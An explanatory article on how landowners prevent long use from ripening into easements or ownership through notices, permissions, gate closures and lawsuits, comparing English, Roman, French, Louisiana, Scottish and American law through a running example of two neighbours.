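# How landowners stop long use from becoming a legal right: notices, permissions, closures and lawsuits

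## How long use becomes a right, and the three ways to stop it

In many legal systems, a person who openly uses another's land for long enough gains a legal right to keep using it. Lawyers call this prescription. The owner signs nothing and usually gets no payment; the right arises because the use continued for years without effective opposition. An owner who wants to prevent this has to act in time, and over the centuries legislators and judges have recognised many ways to do so, from putting a sign on a wall to filing a lawsuit.

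Suppose Mrs Hale owns a house with a side yard in an English town. In January 2000 her neighbour, Mr Price, begins walking across the yard every day without asking her, because it is the quickest way from his back door to the street. She sees him from her kitchen but does not much mind, and says nothing.

Mr Price could gain an easement, a right to use another's land for a limited purpose, such as crossing it or parking on it. In England and Wales he needs at least 20 years of use, according to HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 52*, the official guidance for conveyancers. Mrs Hale would still own the yard, but she could no longer shut him out of it, and the right would pass to whoever bought his house. The right would cover only the kind of use that created it, so 20 years of walking across the yard would not entitle him to drive across it.

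Adverse possession can give someone ownership of land, not just a right to use it. If Mr Price fenced off a strip of the yard and grew vegetables on it, he could eventually own the strip. HM Land Registry's *Practice guide 5* explains that, on unregistered land, long possession gives the squatter a title and the Limitation Act 1980 extinguishes the title of the owner on paper. Squatters on registered land could once rely on 12 years' possession as well. The registry's *Practice guide 4* explains that Parliament changed that rule in 2002 partly because it fitted badly with a register whose entries are supposed to be secure. In *Miller v. Abramson* (2019), a Massachusetts court held that even regular maintenance by a hired landscaper could amount to possession, where a line of plants marked the strip off as the claimant's own. The case appears in Harvard Law School's *Adverse Possession*, a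 collection of notes on American decisions.

### Use "as of right"

Twenty years of crossing will not help Mr Price unless it was what English lawyers call "user as of right", which means use without force, without secrecy and without permission. Judges still often give this test in Latin (*nec vi, nec clam, nec precario*). In this branch of law, "user" is an old noun meaning "use" and never refers to a person.

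Lord Hoffmann gave the standard explanation of why those three things matter in the 1999 House of Lords case *Regina v Oxfordshire County Council and Another, Ex parte Sunningwell Parish Council* (*Sunningwell*). Villagers walked dogs, flew kites and picked blackberries on about ten acres of former church land. When the church authorities got permission to build two houses there, the parish council applied to register the land as a village green, which would have blocked the houses. Registration required 20 years of recreation "as of right", and Lord Hoffmann took the phrase to mean the same for greens as for private easements.

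He said that force, secrecy and permission each make it unreasonable to expect the owner to resist. Nobody should acquire a right by force, so a use forced on an owner does not count against her. An owner who does not know of a use cannot be blamed for letting it continue, and one who has agreed to a use for the time being has nothing to resist. If none of these excuses applies, the owner's inaction counts as acquiescence, which means failing to object to a use that she knows of, or should know of, and could stop. English judges have long treated acquiescence as the basis of the whole doctrine.

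Mr Price's use can be "as of right" even if he does not believe he is entitled to cross. In *Sunningwell*, the planning barrister who held the local inquiry had advised against registration because the villagers did not think of the right as belonging to their village alone. The House of Lords rejected that reasoning. The test is how the use would look to the owner, and a man who crosses a yard daily, in plain view, as if he were entitled to, looks the same whatever he privately thinks.

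Mrs Hale's good nature does not protect her either. The church's lawyer argued that successive rectors had merely tolerated the villagers, and warned against a rule that forces owners to be churlish for fear of losing their land to people they had indulged. Lord Hoffmann replied that toleration is consistent with use as of right, and that the argument, carried too far, would destroy prescription altogether. This is the least comfortable part of his speech, because a rector who lets children toboggan down his field has a decent reason not to resist, yet the 20 years still count against him. Lord Hoffmann did not really deny the difficulty, but said that a balance had to be struck and that Parliament, in its legislation on paths and greens, had given weight to the public interest in keeping open places people had long used.

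### Objecting, permitting and blocking

To claim a right, Mr Price must prove that his use was continuous for 20 years and without force, secrecy or permission. Mrs Hale can defeat the claim if any one of these conditions is not met. Only Mr Price can make his crossing secret, but Mrs Hale can make it contentious, permit it or break its continuity.

A landowner can make the use contentious by objecting to it. Use that continues despite the objection counts as use by "force", a word with a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. In the Court of Appeal's *Winterburn & Anor v Bennett & Anor* (2016), Lord Justice David Richards explained that a claimant who has used no violence must still show that his use was not contentious or allowed only under protest. The court held that clear signs were enough protest, even though everybody had ignored them. So if Mrs Hale fixes a legible notice to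 her gatepost saying "Private yard, no way through", and Mr Price walks past it every morning, his walking no longer counts towards a legal right.

A landowner can also tell someone who crosses her land that he may do so for now. From then on he has her permission, so his use does not count toward a legal right.

The notice forbids Mr Price to enter and the remark over the fence gives him permission, but both prevent prescription, because each removes one of the things he must prove. If he ignores the notice he is a trespasser, whereas if he accepts the invitation he is a guest whom the owner may later ask to stop. An owner who likes her neighbour can therefore protect her land without quarrelling with him, provided she tells him that he has permission, since privately not minding is not enough. If she later withdraws permission and he carries on, his use becomes contentious, and he is no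 better off.

American courts also distinguish between owners who act and owners who stay silent. In *Gentili v. Town of Sturbridge* (2020), a town had acquired an easement by long use and the owner wanted compensation. The highest court of Massachusetts refused it, reasoning that the town had not "taken" anything because the owner had lost the right through inaction, by neither suing for trespass nor giving permission.

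### Gaps, restarts and suspensions

Mrs Hale's remaining option is to lock the gate, so that Mr Price has to go round by the road. This is an interruption, and when she opens the gate again he must start from zero. (Under the Prescription Act 1832 a blockage has this effect only if he puts up with it for a year.)

A mere gap in use is treated differently from an interruption. The Court of Appeal's *Roxlena Limited v The Ramblers' Association* (2026) concerned 18 footpaths and a bridleway through Hayton Wood in Cumbria. The public had walked them from 1990 to 2010, except for about four months in 2001, when an outbreak of foot and mouth disease closed connecting paths and almost everyone stayed away. A planning inspector decided that this gap was too long to overlook, so the public had not enjoyed the paths for a full 20 years. Lord Justice Lewison held that she had applied the wrong test.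 An interruption requires an obstruction or some other overt act against the use. Where people stop for a while, the decision-maker must look back over the whole 20 years, ask why they stopped, and judge whether a reasonable owner would have understood from the use as a whole that people were asserting a continuing right. The UK Supreme Court refused permission to appeal in July 2026, in *Roxlena Limited (Appellant) v R (on the application of Ramblers' Association)* (2026).

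The case was about public paths, but the statute on public paths borrowed its wording from the 1832 Act on private easements, and Lord Justice Lewison relied on cases about private rights throughout. In one of them, *Carr v Foster* (1842), a two-year gap in use did not defeat the claim. Whether a gap is long enough to defeat a claim is a question of fact. One of the judges in *Carr v Foster* would not say that even seven years would be enough, while another judge, in 1884, thought a whole year without use would be, unless there was an explanation consistent with the claimant still asserting the right. If Mr Price spends the summer of 2010 in hospital and resumes his walks in the autumn, Mrs Hale cannot assume that the qualifying period has started again.

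Legislators can also suspend the period. Under the Commons Act 2006, which now governs village greens, any time during which legislation barred the public from the land does not count, and the starting point moves back to make up for it.

The choice between these rules can change the date on which the 20 years are complete by more than ten years. Suppose Mr Price does not cross the yard from January to April 2010. If the gap counts as part of his use, as it may if there is a good explanation, he completes his 20 years in January 2020. If the law suspended the period during the gap, he would complete them in May 2020. If the gap restarted the period, he would not complete them until May 2030.

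An objection or a permission restarts the count, because the claimant needs 20 unbroken years of qualifying use and cannot add the years before it to the years after.

### In time and too late

In the simple version, Mr Price crosses daily from January 2000 with no gaps. If Mrs Hale puts up her notice in January 2012, he has 12 years of use as of right. His use after that is contentious and doesn't count, so his claim fails even if he keeps walking past the notice until 2030. If she takes the notice down in 2015 and doesn't object again, he can start again and could succeed in 2035 at the earliest.

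Now suppose that she does nothing until January 2021. By then Mr Price has 21 years of use, one more than he needs, so he already has his easement and the notice comes too late. The tools in this area of law only stop a right from arising, so none of them can remove his.

English and American courts have applied this rule to owners who acted too late. In *Smith v Brudenell-Bruce*, an English case that the Court of Appeal discussed in *Winterburn*, a cottage owner had used a track to a forest since 1975, and the estate that owned the track wrote to object in October 1998. The letter ended his use as of right, but he kept the right of way because he had already used the track for 23 years. In *Betts v. Smith* (2019), Harvard Law School reports, a Massachusetts owner granted permission 31 years after the neighbours began using a road, and the court still upheld their easement.

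English law has two ways of counting the 20 years. As Lord Hoffmann recounted in the House of Lords case *R (on the application of Godmanchester Town Council) v. Secretary of State* (2007), English judges never accepted that long use creates a right, and presumed instead that some past owner had granted it. At first the supposed grant had to date from before 1189. When claimants could not meet that test, judges told juries to infer a later grant that had since been lost. Few people believed in these lost documents, but the doctrine of "lost modern grant" survives beside the Prescription Act 1832. Under the Act, the 20 years must run up to the lawsuit, so if Mr Price sues in 2024, he cannot rely on it because his last three years of use are contentious. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 12 Advanced topic*, a text on proposals for reform, points out that any 20 years will do under lost modern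 grant, so he can rely on 2000 to 2020.

Under lost modern grant, the use need not still be going on when the dispute begins, according to isurv's *Matthews and another v Herefordshire Council*, a note on a 2011 decision about a right of way over a common. *Access easements*, by the law firm CMS, discusses a similar ruling on a vicar's vehicle access to a church. It advises buyers to inquire carefully, because such rights do not always show up in the title documents or on a visit. HM Land Registry does not require anyone to register them. Mrs Hale could put up her notice in 2021 without either neighbour realising that the right already exists.

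How long a landowner has to act depends on the place. *Section 2*, the Massachusetts General Court's statute on easements by prescription, requires 20 uninterrupted years of use, the same period as in England. In California the usual period is five years, so Mr Price's right would have matured there in January 2005. The 2012 notice, which protects Mrs Hale in England, would have come seven years too late.

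A landowner who objects too late can end up unlawfully interfering with an established right. In *Whiston v Leonard* (2026), a Shropshire sheep farmer's neighbours had a right of way over part of her yard. She put unlocked double gates across it with a large sign asking people to keep them shut at all times, and she told drivers of small vehicles not to turn there. The trial judge found that the closed gates alone did not substantially interfere with the right, but that the gates, sign and challenges together did. She ordered a new sign that mentioned the neighbours' turning area, and forbade the farmer for two years from challenging people who used it. The High Court upheld the finding. The right came from a 1996 deed rather than long use, but an easement gained by prescription binds the owner too. Mrs Hale could have defended her land in 2012 with a gate, a sign and a firm word to visitors,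 but by 2021 the same steps could have put her in the wrong.

Rights gained by long use sometimes end, though rarely because the landowner changes her mind. Mr Price could agree to give his up. In Massachusetts, according to Harvard Law School's account of a 2019 case, an easement ended because a retaining wall and deck had made it practically impossible to use for the full statutory period; non-use alone would not have counted as abandonment. In England, a buyer of registered land may take it free of an easement if she did not know about the easement, a reasonably careful inspection would not have revealed it, and nobody had used it in the year before the transfer. This exception is unlikely to affect Mr Price's right, because he crosses every morning.

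## Roman law and the civil codes: lost possession, lawsuits and formal protest

Early Roman landowners stopped the period of possession by getting the land back, and later ones could stop it by suing. The notice that protects Mrs Hale in England would not have helped them. In AD 531 the emperor Justinian also allowed a formal written protest, but only for owners who could not bring the possessor to court. In France, Louisiana and Scotland, an owner who objects must still, as a rule, go to court.

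### Usucapio and the three nights

Roman citizens could become owners of a thing by possessing it for long enough, a process called *usucapio*, or "taking by use". Under the Twelve Tables, Rome's law code of about 450 BC, this took two years for land and one year for everything else. Squatters could rarely benefit from these short periods, because the jurists, the legal experts whose opinions shaped Roman private law, required a recognised ground for the possession, such as a sale or a gift. Stolarski (2024), in *Just Title as Justification for Acquisitive Prescription*, finds that requirement in the first known statements on the subject, by Trebatius, Sabinus and Cassius. The possessor also needed good faith. Typically he had bought a field from a man he wrongly believed owned it. He could gain the field but not a right of way like Mr Price's, because a statute, the *lex Scribonia*, had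 ruled out usucapio for such rights.

If the buyer lost possession before the period was complete, the period stopped. Roman jurists called this *usurpatio*. It made no difference whether the owner or a stranger had taken the land. If the buyer got it back, he had to start the period again, and he could do so only if he still believed the land was his. The owner did not have to announce or explain anything, but he had to take possession of the land, and if he used force, a court could order him to give it back.

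The Romans applied similar reasoning to wives. In early Rome, a woman who lived with her husband for an unbroken year passed into his legal power. Gaius explains in his *Institutes*, a second-century AD textbook, that the husband in effect acquired her by usucapio through a year's possession, and that she entered his family with the standing of a daughter. Under the Twelve Tables, she could prevent this by spending three nights away from him each year. She then stayed married but remained in her father's power, or independent if she had no father over her.

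Gaius mentions no declaration and no need for the husband's consent. Three nights' absence was enough, but it protected the wife only for that year, so she had to repeat it every year to stay out of her husband's power. All three nights also had to fall within the year. Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), reports the jurist Quintus Mucius's opinion that a woman who began living with a man on 1 January and left him on 27 December had left a day too late. December then had 29 days and the Roman day began at midnight, so the second half of her third night belonged to 1 January and therefore to the next year. By Gaius's time the rule had disappeared, partly through legislation and partly through disuse.

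### When a lawsuit stopped the period

A lawsuit did not stop usucapio. The jurist Paulus, writing around AD 200, held that if the true owner sued a buyer partway through the period, time kept running even after joinder of issue, the step that fixed the dispute for trial. The buyer could therefore become the owner while the case was still going on. The original owner could still recover the land, because the judge could look back to the position at joinder of issue and make the buyer return it. But he had to pursue the case to judgment, because the lawsuit had not stopped the buyer's time.

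Usucapio was for citizens and did not cover most land in the provinces. Long-term possessors there relied on a defence called *longi temporis praescriptio*, "prescription of long time". A possessor could plead it after ten years against an owner who lived in the same place, and after 20 years against one who lived elsewhere. Lawyers disagreed about whether "the same place" meant the same city or the same province until Justinian chose the province. Harke, in *Die longi temporis praescriptio in der diokletianischen Reskriptenpraxis*, credits the lawyers in the emperor Diocletian's chancellery with giving the defence its settled form, which required both a title and good faith.

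An owner could stop this period by suing. *The Enactments of Justinian. The Code. Book VII* (Scott, 1932) translates the relevant rulings from Justinian's Code, a sixth-century collection of imperial laws. In 286, Diocletian and his co-emperor Maximian ruled that the defence was only for people who had obtained property in good faith and enjoyed it continuously, "without its being interrupted by legal proceedings". The emperors Severus and Antoninus had already refused it to a possessor whose right someone had disputed, even if he then stayed for a long time.

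The difference probably comes from how each rule began. Usucapio depended on possession, and being sued did not end a person's possession. Prescription of long time began as a defense against owners who had waited too long to sue, so it was weak against an owner who had sued in time.

The emperors also ruled that time did not run against minors, soldiers on campaign or people absent on public business, so these owners did not have to sue while they were too young or away. Aurelius, one of Diocletian's physicians, complained that others had seized his property while he was away with the emperor's retinue. The emperors replied that he did not need to ask for special protection, because his public service already protected him.

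### Tenants and the yearly proclamation

By the fourth century, a law of Constantine also protected anyone who had held land for himself for 40 years, even without title. This worried landlords, because a family of tenants could easily stay on a farm that long.

On 25 July 365, the emperors Valentinian and Valens ruled that people who pay rent do not count as possessors, because they hold the land for someone else, and that no tenant could become the owner by staying for a long time. In Scott's translation, they reasoned that owners might otherwise lose the land they had leased, or have to evict valuable tenants or "publicly proclaim their ownership every year".

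A yearly proclamation would presumably have stopped the tenant's claim, much as the three nights worked for the wife. The emperors thought it too much to ask. They may have exaggerated the burden, since one proclamation every few decades should have been enough to defeat a 40-year claim. But their objection holds at any interval, because a tenant who pays rent each year already knows whose land it is, and a landlord who forgot the proclamation could lose his farm.

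The emperor Justin later applied the same reasoning to people who held land under *emphyteusis*, a very long or perpetual lease. They could not become owners after 40 years "or any other number of years". Similarly, under the modern French Civil Code, someone who holds land on behalf of another, such as a tenant, cannot acquire it by prescription, however long he stays.

### Justinian's protest

In 424 the emperor Theodosius II set a general limit of 30 years on most claims. An owner who did have to act could not stop this period from running just by petitioning the emperor, even if the reply was favourable and the owner mentioned it in court. A court officer also had to follow up the reply. Scott translates this follow-up as "an agreement" effected through a bailiff, but the Latin word, *conventio*, can also mean a summons, which makes better sense here. On that reading the possessor had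 to hear of the claim.

This left a gap for owners whose opponents could not hear of a claim or answer it. Justinian filled the gap with a law dated 1 October 531. It applied where the possessor was absent, for example because he had left the province, or was an infant or insane and had nobody to represent him. It also covered some cases involving powerful people. Scott's translation is obscure on this point, but Justinian began by listing an adversary's "superior authority" among the things that should not harm an owner.

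An owner in this position could not simply seize the land. He had to take the first of these steps that was open to him:

1. He went to the governor of the province, or sent him a written statement, and filed his complaint before the period ran out.
2. If he could not get to the governor, he went to the bishop of the diocese or to the defender of the city, a local official, and promptly put his claim in writing.
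3. If these officials were away, he published his claim in the place where the possessor had his home. A notary had to sign the statement, or three witnesses if the city had no notaries.

Any of these steps interrupted every kind of prescription, from the three-year to the 40-year. Justinian did not require proof that the possessor had read or heard the protest, and he set no deadline for the owner to follow it with a lawsuit.

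Unlike a modern "private land" sign, the notice went up where the possessor lived, which might be far from the disputed land, and it carried signatures that could later prove when the owner had objected. It was a last resort. If the possessor lived nearby and was fit to answer a claim, the owner had to sue him instead. Justinian said that he wanted to distinguish "between the negligent and the vigilant", and he evidently thought that a vigilant owner would sue if he could.

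He gave people who sued and then gave up 40 years to resume the case, counted from its last step, and let their heirs carry it on. If the last hearing took place in 510, the family could resume the case until 550. He observed that some litigants fell silent because their opponents were powerful or they themselves were weak, and found 30 years later that they had lost everything. He reasoned that someone who had gone to court and failed to finish was different from someone who had never complained.

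Roman lawyers had been stricter in disputes about the status of the dead. Solidoro Maruotti (2010), in *La perdita dell'azione civile*, describes an edict of the emperor Nerva that barred challenges to the status of anyone who had been dead for more than five years. People had used such challenges to attack the position of the dead person's children or freed slaves. A suit brought within the five years kept the question open unless the claimant abandoned it or went to a magistrate without jurisdiction.

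### France

The drafters of the French Civil Code of 1804 kept the Roman distinction between possessors with a title and good faith and those without. Stolarski traces their version through a fourteenth-century French law book, the *Grand Coutumier de France*. Possession must now last 10 years with title and good faith, and 30 years without.

The drafters also divided interruptions into natural ones, where the possessor loses the thing, and civil ones, where somebody takes a legal step. English-speaking lawyers used the same division. *Interruption*, an entry in a law dictionary, describes a natural interruption as an act by which "we cease truly to possess what we formerly possessed". According to the entry, repeated trespasses can also defeat a claim if the claimant knows about them and never sues the trespassers.

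Suppose Mrs Hale's yard is in Lyon, and in January 2000 Mr Price fences off a strip of it for his vegetables, knowing it is hers. He will own the strip in January 2030 unless something interrupts the period. An interruption cancels the years already run, and a new 30-year period begins.

Mr Price can interrupt the period himself by acknowledging Mrs Hale's ownership. She can interrupt it by suing him, even in urgent proceedings for a temporary order, or by an act of enforcement, such as having a court officer carry out a judgment against him. She can also take the strip back, but this counts only if she keeps him out for more than a year. A Roman possessor who lost his field for a week had to start again, but Mr Price can return after 11 months without having to do so.

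If she sues in 2015, the interruption lasts until the case ends. But if she withdraws the claim, lets the case lapse by doing nothing for two years, or finally loses, French law treats the interruption as if it had never happened, and Mr Price's period still ends in 2030. A claim interrupts the period even if she files it in the wrong court or a judge annuls it for a procedural defect. An owner who picks the wrong court therefore fares better under French law than under the Roman rule on the status of the dead, but one who gives up fares much worse than under Justinian's rule.

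Justinian's rule has some merit if a lawsuit matters because the possessor learns from it that the owner objects. Mr Price learns that whether or not the owner goes on with the case. The French rule makes more sense if the purpose of a suit is to get the question decided. If an owner could interrupt the period by filing a claim and dropping it the next week, she could keep a neighbour in doubt for ever at very little cost.

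A letter from Mrs Hale does not interrupt prescription, even if she sends it by registered post and formally demands the strip back. French law has a special rule that lets a registered letter do this, but only in some insurance disputes. If Mr Price writes in 2020 to ask whether he can keep using "your strip" for another summer, he has probably acknowledged her ownership, which would interrupt prescription and mean that his 20 years of use no longer count.

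French owners have less to watch for than English ones, although having to sue a neighbour over a vegetable patch seems a heavy burden. Under the Civil Code, acts that an owner merely tolerates cannot give rise to a right by prescription, so the rector's argument that failed in *Sunningwell* would have been stronger in France. Long use alone cannot create a right of way there either. The Code allows prescription only for easements that are both visible and continuous, such as a window overlooking a neighbour's land. Walking across a yard is not continuous, because someone has to do it each time. Mr Price could cross every morning for 50 years without gaining a right to do so, and Mrs Hale would not have to write to him or sue.

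### Louisiana and Scotland

Louisiana's civil code grew out of French and Spanish law, and it sets periods of ten and 30 years for gaining ownership of land through long use. Stolarski notes that a ten-year claimant needs good faith and a written title filed in the public records of the parish (county). Since 1978, Louisiana has also allowed long use to create a right of way if there is a visible sign of it, such as a roadway, so an owner there has more to watch for than one in France.

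The older Louisiana code used the French labels for natural and civil interruption, and the present rules still follow the distinction. The period stops when the possessor loses possession. But if he recovers the land within a year, or sues within that year and recovers it later, the law treats the interruption as never having happened. So if an owner retakes a strip in March and lets the neighbour return in August, the neighbour's period continues as if it had never stopped.

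An owner can also interrupt the period by filing suit, and the possessor can do so by acknowledging the owner's right. A suit in the proper court interrupts the period on the day it is filed. A suit in the wrong court does so only if the defendant receives the court papers before the period runs out, so it matters whether he has heard of the claim, as it did under the law of 424. If the owner abandons the case, voluntarily dismisses it or fails to pursue it at trial, the suit no longer counts as an interruption. A private demand letter does not interrupt the period, but the possessor's reply may if it admits the owner's right.

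In Scotland the main statute is the Prescription and Limitation (Scotland) Act 1973. Mr Price could gain a right to cross the yard (a servitude) after 20 continuous years of use that was open, peaceable and "without judicial interruption". The fenced strip would be harder to gain, because he would need a registered deed as well as ten years' possession.

A judicial interruption is a claim, made in court or in arbitration, that challenges the possession. Anyone with a proper interest can make one, and in court it normally takes effect on the day of the claim. Under the Act, an action in the Court of Session, Scotland's highest civil court, does not count if the person suing issues a summons but never has it "called", the step that brings the case before the court. Otherwise, the Act has no equivalent of the French and Louisiana rules that cancel an interruption when the owner abandons the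 lawsuit.

A letter from Mrs Hale would not be a judicial interruption in Scotland either. She could lock the gate and argue that Mr Price's use was no longer continuous, or argue from a series of angry letters that it was not peaceable. Both arguments would depend on how a court later judged the facts, whereas a claim lodged in the nineteenth year would stop the period on a date she could prove.

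## Nineteenth-century England and America: yearly closures, the one-year rule and the dispute over protest

An English landowner in the early nineteenth century could keep a path private without suing anyone. The usual method was to close it for one day a year.

In *Trustees of the British Museum v Finnis* (1833), Mr Justice Patteson told the jury that if a man continually lets the public pass over his land, they may gain a right to do so "after a user of very few years". An owner who means only to give them a licence, or permission, should do something to show it. Patteson said "the common course" was to close the way for one day every year, and he believed that Lincoln's Inn, an old society of barristers in London, did this. Lord Hoffmann later reviewed the case, along with several other old ones, in the House of Lords in *Godmanchester*.

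Owners acted so often because no statute fixed how many years of public use made a path a highway. A path became a highway through dedication, meaning that its owner gave it to the public, and juries could infer the gift from how people had used the path. Lord Hoffmann doubted that many country paths began with a deliberate gift, and thought good nature, ignorance and inertia were likelier explanations. A jury could also choose one of those explanations, so verdicts were hard to predict, and an owner who waited ten years might already be too late. Where the law sets a fixed period, an owner can interrupt use less often. In California water disputes, where the period is five years, one interruption in five years can defeat a claim if it clearly challenges the claimant's right.

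A person who finds the gate locked learns that the owner thinks he can shut it. When it opens again the next day, she has reason to think she is using it with his permission. Turning people away for one day therefore works mainly as permission for the other 364. The method's weakness is that anyone who doesn't come that way on the day of the closure learns nothing from it. English judges have not treated a yearly closure as always enough, and the outcome depends on the facts.

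The judges did insist on some outward act. In *Barraclough v Johnson* (1838), Mr Justice Littledale said that a jury could find that an owner had dedicated a path if he let people use it every day, even if he declared that he did not mean to dedicate it. He should have shown his intention "by putting up a gate, or by some other act". In *Regina v Broke* (1859), a landowner on trial for blocking a highway claimed that he had told his servants to let only seafaring men and pilots use the path and turn everyone else back. Chief Baron Pollock said these instructions could not help him unless the people on the path knew of them and were walking there because of them.

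Without this rule, any owner could have defeated the public's claim by testifying decades later about his private intentions. Lord Hoffmann found no early case in which a judge asked a jury to consider an act that the path's users would not have noticed.

### Closed streets and a beer festival

American universities and property owners also adopted the yearly closure. In April 1961, Harvard University closed many of its streets in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to cars for a day and posted signs declaring the land private. The Harvard Crimson reported in *University Closes Streets* that the closure was annual and meant to keep the streets private.

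The New York City Zoning Resolution (2007) contains a similar provision for the Manhattanville district, where Columbia University has built a new campus. Owners there must keep most of their open areas accessible to the public day and night. They may close them one day a year "to preserve the private ownership of such areas", but only on a non-holiday weekend day in January. The city presumably chose a time when few people would mind, which also means that few will find out. Such a closure would have been a poor signal in Patteson's day, although a New York owner can also point to the zoning rules to explain why the public is on the land.

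An owner who shuts people out for ordinary business reasons can also protect the land without meaning to. In the High Court case *R (Mann) v Somerset County Council* (2012), local people wanted to register a rough field of about three acres behind the Pen Mill Hotel in Yeovil as a village green. They had used it for recreation for 20 years. The owner occasionally held a beer festival and funfair on part of the field and charged for entry. People without tickets could not go into the marquee, but they could walk round it and still use the rest of the grass.

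The inspector who held the local inquiry decided that everyone had been using the whole field with permission. He reasoned that the owner had asserted a right to exclude people by keeping them out of the marquee, so they used the field on other days only because the owner chose not to exclude them. He distinguished a Supreme Court case about a golf course at Redcar, where walkers had given way to golfers out of courtesy and the owner had shut nobody out. Judge Robert Owen upheld the decision. The owner had to do something positive on the land to show that the public was there with its permission, but it did not need to put up a notice or explain itself. Charging for entry was enough, and a single such event in the 20 years might be sufficient.

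This stretches Patteson's reasoning a long way. At Lincoln's Inn, the gate stopped people from doing what they might later claim a right to do. A Yeovil dog walker who saw a ticket desk outside a marquee could reasonably have concluded that the owner was selling beer and music, not that he needed the owner's permission to walk his dog there in February. Judge Owen answered that excluding people from part of the field could be taken to refer to all of it unless there was a clear reason to think otherwise. An owner who relies on this depends on an inference that many visitors probably never drew.

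### A year to respond to a locked gate

The one-year rule in the Prescription Act 1832 makes a one-day closure much less useful against Mr Price, who claims a private right of way.

Under section 2 of the Act, if Mr Price has crossed the yard for 20 years without interruption, Mrs Hale cannot defeat his claim merely by showing that the crossing began after 1189. She can still defeat it in the other ways available before the Act, for example by proving that he had permission. After 40 years his right becomes "absolute and indefeasible" unless he crossed under a consent given by deed or in writing. A single spoken permission in 2000 could therefore defeat a claim in 2020 but might not defeat one in 2040, so Mrs Hale would be wise to put hers in writing.

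Section 4 requires the 20 years to run up to the lawsuit. Lord Hoffmann explained in *Godmanchester* that this rule alone would have let any owner win by locking a gate. The claimant would need at least a few days to get to court, and because he could not cross during those days, he could never show 20 unbroken years up to the suit.

Parliament solved this by giving him time to sue. An obstruction counts as an interruption only if he has "submitted to or acquiesced in" it for a year after learning of it and of who was responsible. If Mr Price finds a padlock on the gate but does not know who put it there, the year has not begun.

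Suppose he began crossing on 1 January 2000 and Mrs Hale locks the gate on 1 March 2019. He knows at once that she did it. He has crossed for only 19 years and two months, so if he sues that spring he will lose. If he waits and sues on 1 February 2020, he can count back 20 years from that day. The gate will have been locked for only 11 months, which is too short to count as an interruption. By the middle of March 2020 he will have submitted to the closure for more than a year, and it will be too late to sue.

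If Mrs Hale had locked the gate in March 2018, the year would have ended in March 2019, before Mr Price could complete his 20 years of use. An owner who relies only on a locked gate therefore has 19 years to act. The answers are different under the doctrine of lost modern grant, where any 20 years of use is enough. The table assumes that Mr Price does not complain about the lock and Mrs Hale has no other defence.

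| Gate locked | Mr Price sues | Claim under the 1832 Act | Claim under lost modern grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2018 | 1 February 2020 | Fails: he submitted to the lock for over a year | Fails: only 18 years of use |
| 1 March 2019 | 1 February 2020 | Succeeds: the lock is not yet an interruption | Fails: only 19 years of use |
| 1 March 2021 | 1 February 2024 | Fails: he submitted to the lock for over a year | Succeeds: he can rely on 2000 to 2020 |

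Mr Price can gain more time by objecting to the lock, because a person who objects may not be submitting, but he has to be able to prove that he objected. Estates Gazette reported a case in which a claimant sued in August 1984 over the blocking of his light. The trial judge found that he had not acquiesced, but he lost on appeal because he had the burden of proof and the court was not satisfied that he had objected before he consulted his solicitor in February 1982. A claimant who keeps his anger about a locked gate to himself is in no better position than the landowner in *Broke* who gave private orders to his servants.

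Shorter blockages can still matter as evidence. In *Eaton v Swansea Waterworks* (1851), which the Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Lehigh Valley Railroad v. McFarlan* discusses, a landowner kept stopping up a trench whenever anyone reopened it. A juror asked about the legal effect of perpetual warfare between the parties, and the judge did not answer him properly. The court held that blockages lasting less than a year might show that the use had been contentious all along. Oddly, in modern English law, a clear notice from Mrs Hale makes Mr Price's use contentious at once, but her gate must stay locked for a year to count as an interruption. She could argue that the lock was also an objection, and a sign beside it would make that easier to argue.

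The Act also protects owners who cannot defend themselves. Under section 7, time does not count towards the 20 years while the owner is a child or of unsound mind, much as Diocletian's rulings had excused minors. The same applies to married women, who in 1832 had little control over their own land. Section 7 no longer helps the owner once a claimant has 40 years of use.

Lawyers have disliked the Act almost from the start. Getzler, in *Lord Tenterden's 1832 Prescription Act*, quotes a law reform committee that said in 1966 that the Act "has no friends". The historian William Holdsworth complained that, by counting the period of use back from the lawsuit, its drafters had created a race between a claimant trying to sue and an owner trying to interrupt the use first. Getzler is more sympathetic, suggesting that Parliament may have wanted to give owners a chance to challenge a use, and to spare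 buyers from discovering that their land was subject to a right nobody had exercised for years. He also argues that the politicians behind the Act cared more about tithes, the payments that farmers owed to the clergy, than about a tidy law of easements.

Getzler notes a 2011 Court of Appeal decision in which permission given after 20 years of use could still defeat a claim under the Act. If Mr Price has crossed since 2000 and accepts Mrs Hale's permission in 2021, he may lose his statutory claim because he did not sue before accepting it. He should still have a claim under lost modern grant, a doctrine judges kept partly to help people in his position.

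### *Dalton v Angus*: can an owner just object?

The House of Lords confirmed in *Dalton v Angus* (1881) that the doctrine of lost modern grant had survived the Act. A coach factory in Newcastle had collapsed after excavations next door, and its owners claimed that long use had given them a right to support from the neighbouring soil. Lord Blackburn said that the Act had not abolished the doctrine, because otherwise ancient rights would have ended whenever the same person occupied both properties for a year.

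The case also raised the question of how a neighbour could have stopped the right from arising. Mrs Hale can lock a gate, but a landowner whose soil supports a factory can physically interrupt the support only by digging, which might bring the factory down.

Mr Justice Fry, one of seven judges whom the Lords asked for advice, broke acquiescence in a right of way into five ingredients:

1. One person does something on another's land.
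2. He has no right to do it.
3. The owner knows that he is doing it.
4. The owner has the power to stop him, either by her own act or by going to court.
5. She refrains from doing so for so long that it is reasonable for a court to say she may not stop him later.

All five ingredients are present if Mrs Hale watches Mr Price from her kitchen for 20 years and does nothing. The answer is less clear if she writes to him every January telling him to stop, but never locks the gate or sues. She has not used her power to stop him, so on a literal reading the fifth ingredient is present. But Fry also described the right as one enjoyed "by the tacit consent of the sufferer", and her letters show that she did not consent.

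Mr Justice Bowen suggested that a neighbour "ought perhaps, on principle" to be able to stop a use from being peaceable by "continuous and unmistakable protests", without interrupting it. He was discussing support for buildings. The Court of Appeal observed in *Winterburn* that actively interrupting the use in such cases would normally be wholly disproportionate.

Other judges in the case disagreed. Mr Justice Field thought that only interrupting the use could stop it from becoming a right. Mr Justice Lindley accepted that if acquiescence was essential, a protest ought to be enough to disprove it, but he could find no authority for this. He concluded that the neighbour's consent or dissent did not matter unless the neighbour had disturbed the use. Bowen's remark was tentative, and it concerned a neighbour with no sensible way to interrupt the use. But later English judges applied it to ordinary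 paths and car parks, and it helped produce the modern rule that a sign can be enough to prevent a right from arising.

### American courts on words alone

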